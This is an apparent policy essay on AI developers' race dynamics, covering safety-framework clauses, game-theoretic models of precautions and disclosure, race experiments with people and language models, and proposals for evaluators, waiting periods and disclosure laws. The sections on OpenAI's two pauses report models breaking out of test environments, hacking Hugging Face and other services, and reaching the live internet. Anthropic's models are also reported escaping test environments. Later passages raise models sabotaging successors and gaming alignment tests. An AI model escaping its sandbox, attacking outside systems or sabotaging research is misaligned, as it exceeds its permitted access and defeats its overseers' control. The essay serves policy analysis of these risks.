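Time magazine reported that when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same year, the threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could put a Meta model below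 it.

These clauses have different triggers. OpenAI's and Google's depend on a rival's safeguards, which no developer can observe in the information model. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions protect the world less if someone else has already released a system with the same danger. That is plausible for misuse, but in the extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which both rivals' precautions count, a unit of precaution is worth the same however careless the rival is.

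OpenAI's rule limits how far it can cut its safeguards, because it must stay more careful than its rival. If two companies both followed the rule, neither could respond to the other's cuts by going lower still. How far safeguards could fall would then depend on whichever developer had no such rule.

Anthropic's clause resembles the model's solution under public information, in which a leader uses its lead to improve safety. But it is hard to know when the clause applies, because the leading American companies are so close that they cannot tell from each other's released models which of them is ahead. Two such companies could each reasonably doubt that it was leading, and then neither would have to delay. Prompt news of who was ahead could therefore make the leader more careful under the clause, whereas in the model a narrow lead that everyone can see is a reason to take fewer precautions.

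### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. Soon afterwards it found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber-security.

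OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It was also isolating its research systems more strictly, at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored.

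The second pause followed the escape of 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and on 25 September extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It explained that its argument for the system's safety had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

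OpenAI attributed both pauses to accidents and the abilities of its own models, not to any rival's progress. So the pauses were not reactions to news of a rival, but they do show a developer pausing while it knew that rivals were close. If the second is counted from 25 September, the pauses lasted about three weeks in total, roughly the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on the cyber-attack test. If a lead of that size had seemed likely to decide the race, pausing would have greatly increased OpenAI's risk of losing it.

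There are less flattering explanations for the pauses. They were partial, since smaller training runs continued in August and customers could still use ChatGPT in September. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and another hack might have brought regulation or lawsuits. OpenAI may also have thought its internal model was so strong that it could stop without losing its lead, which would fit the information model's prediction for a leader that is comfortably ahead.

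Anthropic became more careful in the same months, also after accidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 cyber-security test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped from test environments, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. It then moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Both sides of the Moon race had likewise stopped to redesign their spacecraft after fatal accidents in 1967. Accidents seem to change precautions more visibly than news of a rival does. Developers cannot respond to accidents in a model where they choose once and the first disaster ends everything.

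### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon gave their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

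This was also news of a rival, but about its intentions rather than its capability. Critics explain the companies' support for Amodei by arguing that government limits could protect all the established companies from newcomers. This is a better explanation than that a leader might call for a slowdown to protect its lead, because the companies could not all have been leading. The calls for a slowdown could also be sincere and still change nothing, because a company gives up very little by asking everyone to slow down.

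Since then, the companies' offers have mostly been conditional on what others do. OpenAI supports pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" and government monitoring and incentives. It has also promised to work with other developers on common standards "with or without government support". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. Companies that expected to do better if they all raced would have no reason to ask for joint limits, so these statements fit the middle region of the deployment-lag model, where both racing and pacing are equilibria.

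Developers took some steps without waiting for an agreement. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. But Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, including researchers and employees who feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

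The American government, by contrast, chose not to slow down. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot", as Condon reports. In the information model, a developer with a wide and well-known lead is the one best able to take precautions, but Trump gave the lead as a reason to keep going. He also thinks that fears about AI are overblown, and a leader who sees little danger has little reason to use its lead to take precautions. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that all rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is.

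### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid the problem of other explanations, because the researcher decides what each player knows. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points every round:

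| Own choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, which players who tied for first split. Winners then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

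The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people with a taste for gambling would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent.

The payoffs help to explain this. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, and its expected earnings rise to about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 points when it is 90 per cent. The slightest lead decides this race, so it tests the case of unlimited decisiveness.

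A post hoc analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people found that a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. Each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This second effect is fragile. It was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the estimates point slightly the other way for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

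The title's claim about falling behind also needs care, because everyone in the experiment had the same ability and a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than its rival. A losing player had therefore also seen its rival take more risks. Resentment, imitation and fear of losing would all produce the same choices, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these results as causal. In the race model, by contrast, a follower starts with a lower capability, whatever its rival has done.

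Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied enormously between models:

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages could behave differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano responded mainly to who was ahead. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whatever its rival did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when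 the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders took more risk than those in last place. Adding a fourth and fifth player did not steadily raise the share of Unsafe choices in either of the two models tested.

Some language models may not have understood the game well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven compared with people, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Models' choices also depended heavily on what sort of executive they were told to play. The Unsafe share was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious. These results are better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how a company would behave.

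Neither experiment varied what players knew about their rivals. Players could always see a rival's progress and past choices, so they knew how careful it had been as well as how far it had got. This is more than the race model means by public information. The experiments also had no disaster that harmed every player. A reckless winner hurt only itself, and a loser kept its points however many risks it had taken.

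### Checking the predictions

OpenAI knew in August and September that a rival was close, and it added precautions both times. This counts most clearly against the simple claim that a developer will cut its precautions when it knows a rival is close. It does not contradict the information model, which predicts cuts only when decisiveness and enmity are high. With the middle guesses of both for AI, the model predicts full precautions whatever the rivals know. The pauses are therefore some evidence that OpenAI did not believe a few weeks would decide the race. They would be evidence against the model only if OpenAI's leaders had believed this and paused anyway.

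The evidence that secrecy is dangerous is weaker than it looks. The Navier–Stokes effort shows that a vague rumour can set off a sprint within a day, and that the rumour can exaggerate the rival's progress. The model predicts that weak developers will cut their safeguards under private information, but the developer that sprinted was strong and reports no cut. A good test would need a developer that knew it was behind, did not know by how much, and later disclosed how it had changed its safety work. Several Chinese companies may meet the first two conditions, but outsiders know too little about their precautions to tell whether they changed.

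The repeated models fit the evidence somewhat better. They assume that rivals respond to each other's restraint, and people in the experiment did respond to the other player's last move. Rival executives also voiced support for Amodei's call, although nobody yet knows whether any of them slowed down because another had.

The information model compares private with public information, but no episode or experiment has made that comparison while holding everything else constant. An experiment could do so cheaply. Suppose players receive capabilities between 0 and 2, the better performance always wins, and losing is as bad as a disaster. Two players with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 who know only their own should choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.65. If both capabilities are public, the leader should drop to 0.2 and the follower to zero. The winner's risk of disaster would rise from 25 to 80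 per cent, which should be detectable even if players calculate badly. Repeating the race with a larger role for luck would then test whether close rivals become more careful when a small lead no longer settles the outcome.

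## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

AI companies cannot wait for that experiment, because they decide what to reveal each time they train a new model. Calls for "transparency" give them little guidance, since the word covers four kinds of information: how capable a system is, how the developer built it, what dangers the developer has found, and what precautions it is taking.

Anything a company publishes reaches its rivals, but an evaluator or government agency can act on what the company tells it without passing the information on. Developers and governments can also inform a rival directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

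### What each kind of information does to a race

Promptly disclosing what a system can do helps rivals keep an agreement to slow down. Without an agreement, it can tempt close rivals to cut precautions if a small lead might decide the race. There is little reason to publish details of how a developer built its system, because they help followers catch up. The exception is safety methods that do not also make models more capable. An evaluator may still need to see the unpublished details to predict how fast the developer will progress.

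In the information model, developers never see a rival's precautions, but the model's payoffs imply that seeing them could help a great deal. Two tied developers with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 5 each choose a safety level of 0.44 and face a 56 per cent risk of disaster. If one of them can commit first, visibly and irreversibly, its best choice is full precautions. The other no longer has to fear a last-minute cut and responds with a safety level of 0.81, so the risk falls to about 14 per cent. The developer that commits wins only 28 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.34 because its rival is much safer. The rival's payoff rises further, to 0.61, so each would prefer the other to go first.

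A company can rewrite its published safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so such a policy is not a commitment of this kind. Someone would have to check that the precautions were in place and stayed in place.

Publishing precautions can also help without any commitment. Amodei argues that other companies adopt safety methods once they can read about them, and that recruitment spreads good practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to gain this influence, and so pushes others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but notes that a company can set an example from second place. This weakens the argument for leading more than the argument for publishing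 precautions.

### Warnings that reveal progress

News of a danger is harder to classify, because a developer usually has to build a powerful system to discover what it can do. Ding models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software, but it also lets a rival infer that the laboratory has probably made progress.

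In Ding's example, 70 per cent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and a rival gains by accelerating if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least 60 per cent. The rival's acceleration reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1, because an advanced one has a larger lead to lose. Preparing a warning reduces the sender's payoff by a random amount between 0 and 12. The benefit of issuing one, which Ding calls the return to reporting, is 4.

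If the rival never accelerated after a warning, advanced and other laboratories would report at the same rate. Advanced laboratories would then send 70 per cent of warnings, and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, most advanced laboratories would stay silent. Only 44 per cent of warnings would come from them, so accelerating would not be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to keep their share of warnings at 60 per cent.

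Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot see but that reaches fewer defenders. Among advanced laboratories that report, about a third use this channel. The rival accelerates after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report more often than without the channel.

That improvement depends heavily on an outside reward. Only 0.75 of the return of 4 comes from the laboratory's own interest in preventing an accident, and the other 3.25 is a subsidy or some other benefit, such as good publicity. The table shows the effect on the chance of an accident, which is 3.6 per cent without any warnings. The second row applies Ding's formulas to a case the paper does not work out.

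| Outside reward | Confidential channel | Chance that a public warning triggers acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 11% | −0.020 |
| 0 | Yes | 8% | −0.024 |
| 1.725 | No | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | No | 61% | −0.024 |
| 3.25 | Yes | 8% | −0.159 |
| 6.25 | No | 100% | +0.077 |

A confidential channel for warnings hardly matters unless laboratories are rewarded for reporting, because otherwise few report and rivals seldom react. When the reward is large, the channel lets laboratories collect it without alerting a rival. A regulator that wants to encourage warnings should therefore reward confidential ones at least as generously as public ones.

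Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward. Preparing a warning takes resources, and issuing it lets a rival move faster, so an unrewarded laboratory would warn only if it expected to prevent more harm than the rival's acceleration caused. The proof assumes that the laboratory and the public face the same accident. If a warning protects a company's own customers while a faster rival endangers everybody else, the warning is no longer guaranteed to reduce the overall risk.

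It also fails if warnings are good for business. When Sam Altman called the Mythos Preview announcement "fear-based marketing", he was in effect accusing Anthropic of collecting an outside reward. The announcement fits the model imperfectly anyway, because it included benchmark results, whereas a warning in the model proves only that the danger exists and the rival has to guess the rest.

Whether news of progress spurs or discourages a rival depends on how far behind the rival is. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. The news would discourage a rival that was too far behind, which is what Khrushchev hoped to achieve by exaggerating the number of Soviet missiles.

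Compulsory warnings work differently from voluntary ones because advanced laboratories can't choose to stay silent. In the same example, a rival that reads a compulsory public warning sees a 70 per cent chance that the sender is advanced and always accelerates, and the accident risk rises by 0.2 percentage points. If every laboratory with proof of danger must instead report it confidentially, the risk falls by 0.4 points, and it still falls unless more than half of the reports leak. These figures come from invented inputs, but the reasoning supports telling a government or evaluator first whenever defenders can act without a public announcement.

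### Why developers hide breakthroughs

Developers have stronger reasons to hide how they made progress than to hide the progress itself. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two companies racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use an existing technology or first look for a faster one. A company that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

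Licensing would speed up innovation, but applying for a patent alerts the rival, which may then give up its own search for the new technology and rush to finish with the old one. That gives the rival a better alternative to buying a licence, so it will pay less for one. Kim and Poggi find that companies conceal breakthroughs when the prize for winning is very large and the law will probably let them keep using their secret technology even if a rival patents it. When the prize is moderate, they disclose and license.

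AI companies fit the conditions for concealment. They expect an enormous prize, and a rival would struggle to prove that a company was using a particular training method inside its own data centres. Anthropic's silence about the research behind Mythos Preview is therefore unsurprising. Kim and Poggi count such secrecy as a loss because they measure success by the speed of innovation. Slower copying may be an advantage when the technology is dangerous. Hiding a safety method is a loss by either standard, though, and companies have the same motive to hide one that also improves their products.

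### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology in exchange for some of the leader's other technical discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they are not building weapons.

When the reward for being first is high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard very close behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up for other knowledge, while one very far behind poses no threat that the leader would share knowledge to remove. Knowledge has an advantage over money because a leader that pays a laggard to stay out may stop paying once it has won, whereas a laggard that has received technical knowledge can still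 resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain also doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

The gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models might fall within the workable range, although nobody has calculated that range for AI. The gap of a few weeks between American companies is probably too small. Finding something to share is the larger difficulty. Knowledge about reactors only partly helps a weapons programme, whereas a better way to train medical AI might improve every other kind of model. Safety methods and finished applications, such as a new drug, would be less risky to share.

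### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. The White House Accord, which Amodei called only "a start", also calls for outside evaluators, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is a single page, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

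Embedded evaluators can learn all four kinds of information without publishing any of them, and can see what outside testers miss. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they put on public versions, and that published evaluations may not reflect how they use those models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A visible commitment to precautions would require proof that the safeguards are switched on, which an evaluator inside the company can check.

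Evaluators could also make a pause easier to agree on by not revealing who is ahead, and easier to maintain by exposing cheating. An evaluator with access to both companies could report only whether each was keeping to the agreed pace. A mistaken report could restart the race, so companies would need a way to challenge a report before anyone acted on it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private auditing can work yet. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned during training to pass it. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public so that other researchers can examine it.

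This is a strong argument for publishing evidence of danger, even though Ding's model gives a reason to keep some of it confidential. Scientists need to know what a model did, but seldom which company built it or how far ahead that company is, so one compromise is to publish the model's behaviour and withhold the rest. METR's joint report on four companies' internal models did something similar. Evidence about a new training method or an unpatched vulnerability would still have to stay private for a time.

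Evaluators are also not fully independent. Companies control what they see, and Anthropic withdrew part of METR's study midway. Evaluators who move between companies might also carry secrets, which would help followers catch up.

### Waiting before a model builds its successor

In his November essay, Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026) says in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

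Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these steps would gain. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because research would continue during it. Lifland stresses that all the estimates are highly uncertain.

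A wait that applies to everyone doesn't shrink the leader's head start, but it lengthens the cycle in which each model helps to build a better one. A small lead therefore takes longer to grow into a decisive one, which would lower decisiveness.

A voluntary wait could have the opposite effect, because a developer can gain time by dropping it. If a three-month lead makes a developer a three-to-one favourite, adding 60 to 90 days of precautions raises decisiveness by about 0.7 to 1.1. The rule therefore needs enforcement. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended, unless the auditor approved emergency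 use. Rivals would learn nothing about the model's capability. But the auditor would still need access to the developer's computers to know that the developer was not using unfiled versions.

Other objections concern the size and fairness of the rule. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland judges a limit on the share of computing power that companies devote to capability research to be about as good as the rule or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei should not set the pace of a race that his own company is winning. A law that binds every company answers this objection better than a voluntary promise.

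### Public release before internal research

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring a developer to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next. This would reveal the developer's progress, which a waiting period alone would not. Brinton proposed a similar rule a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public* and calculated that Anthropic's internal models had been on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's own capability index.

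Patel argues that the gap will grow, because releasing a model takes work that slows research, and income from customers matters less to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first. Some evidence suggests that private access is already valuable. Liberty (2026) reports in *Living One Model Ahead* that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and said it had brought some plans forward by six months.

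Patel's rule would remove most of the deployment lag. Rivals could test a model for three months before it contributed to a successor, which would give them time to respond if a developer broke an agreement to slow down. The rule would also stop a company from building a long secret lead. Without an agreement, though, it would every few months show close rivals how close they are.

Patel's main safety argument is that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to use in building its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping a user make a weapon, they may also fail to catch it sabotaging its successor. This is persuasive as a warning about internal use, but the two dangers differ. Millions of users will include some who try to misuse the model, while a company can limit internal access to trusted staff. A model could also behave well for customers and still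 sabotage research. Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the rule overall but doubts that an uneventful public release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for research.

The rule also gives followers three months to distil a model before its developer can use it for research. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to help with advanced AI research, but a rival could still train on the model's other answers. Because the three months start at release, a developer in a hurry would also have a new reason to shorten its safety tests. Adding a minimum testing period would reduce that incentive.

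### Disclosure laws

Some laws already require AI developers to disclose different information to different audiences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

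It is sensible for the public to learn about precautions while officials receive the more sensitive information about dangers. The laws also apply to a company's competitors, so reporting honestly does not put it at a disadvantage. California's summaries are especially useful because they cover models that no outsider can test.

The weakness of these laws is the quality of what companies report. Companies write their own frameworks and may remove trade secrets from what they publish, so a reader cannot easily tell whether a company is careful or has only worded its documents carefully. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong. None of these laws gives a rival a prompt and comparable measure of progress, so they would do little to support an agreement to slow down, but they are also unlikely to prompt a rival to speed up.

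### Government power to block a model

Anthropic has privately offered Congress a bill that goes further. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would give evaluators registered with the Commerce Department 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's control.

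The 72-hour report resembles Ding's confidential channel, with the advantage that the recipient has the power to act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics of the draft told reporters it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for AI, because a model that could sabotage its successors may do no visible harm for months. Companies could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

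In his November essay, Amodei calls for broader government powers to block internal training and use, as well as public release, if the risk is unacceptable. A defined process would be meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its judgements to be disputed whatever the process, because the science of measuring risk is so immature.

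Reviewing models only before public release could make a race worse. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this kind of review suits products whose main danger is to the customer, such as cars. An AI developer can cause a disaster with a model it uses only in its own laboratory. If officials delay the release of a developer's best model but not its internal use, the developer can keep using it while rivals wait longer to see it.

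Publicly blocking a model would also show rivals that its developer had built something powerful, just as a public warning does. The government may also be in the race itself. A president who sees a lead over China as a reason not to slow down might respond to a confidential report of a breakthrough by asking for more breakthroughs.

### Matching disclosure to the race

A developer or regulator first has to judge how close the rivals are, how much a small lead matters, and whether anyone can slow down in response to what they learn. Evidence of serious danger should reach an evaluator or government quickly in every case below.

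| Gap | Decisiveness | Can rivals slow down together? | Disclosure favoured | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Low | Not needed | Publish capabilities, precautions and most evidence of danger; protect methods | Small leads turn out to matter more than developers thought, or published results help rivals to copy |
| Small | High | No | Publish verified precautions; give capability results to evaluators first | Rumours replace facts, leaks reveal how close the race is, or evaluators miss what a company hides |
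| Small | High | Yes | Have evaluators report promptly whether each rival is keeping to the agreed pace | The report comes too late, a false alarm restarts the race, or a company secretly cuts precautions instead of speeding up |
| Moderate | High | Yes, if the laggard gains from it | Share safety methods and other discoveries in return for restraint | The shared knowledge helps the laggard to build the forbidden technology |
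| Large | High | No | Make the size of the lead known, but not the methods behind it | The leader uses its lead to go faster, or a hostile follower gambles anyway |
| Unknown | Possibly high | Unclear | Give evaluators access to internal models and enforce a wait before research use | The wait is too short, or rivals outside the rule keep going |
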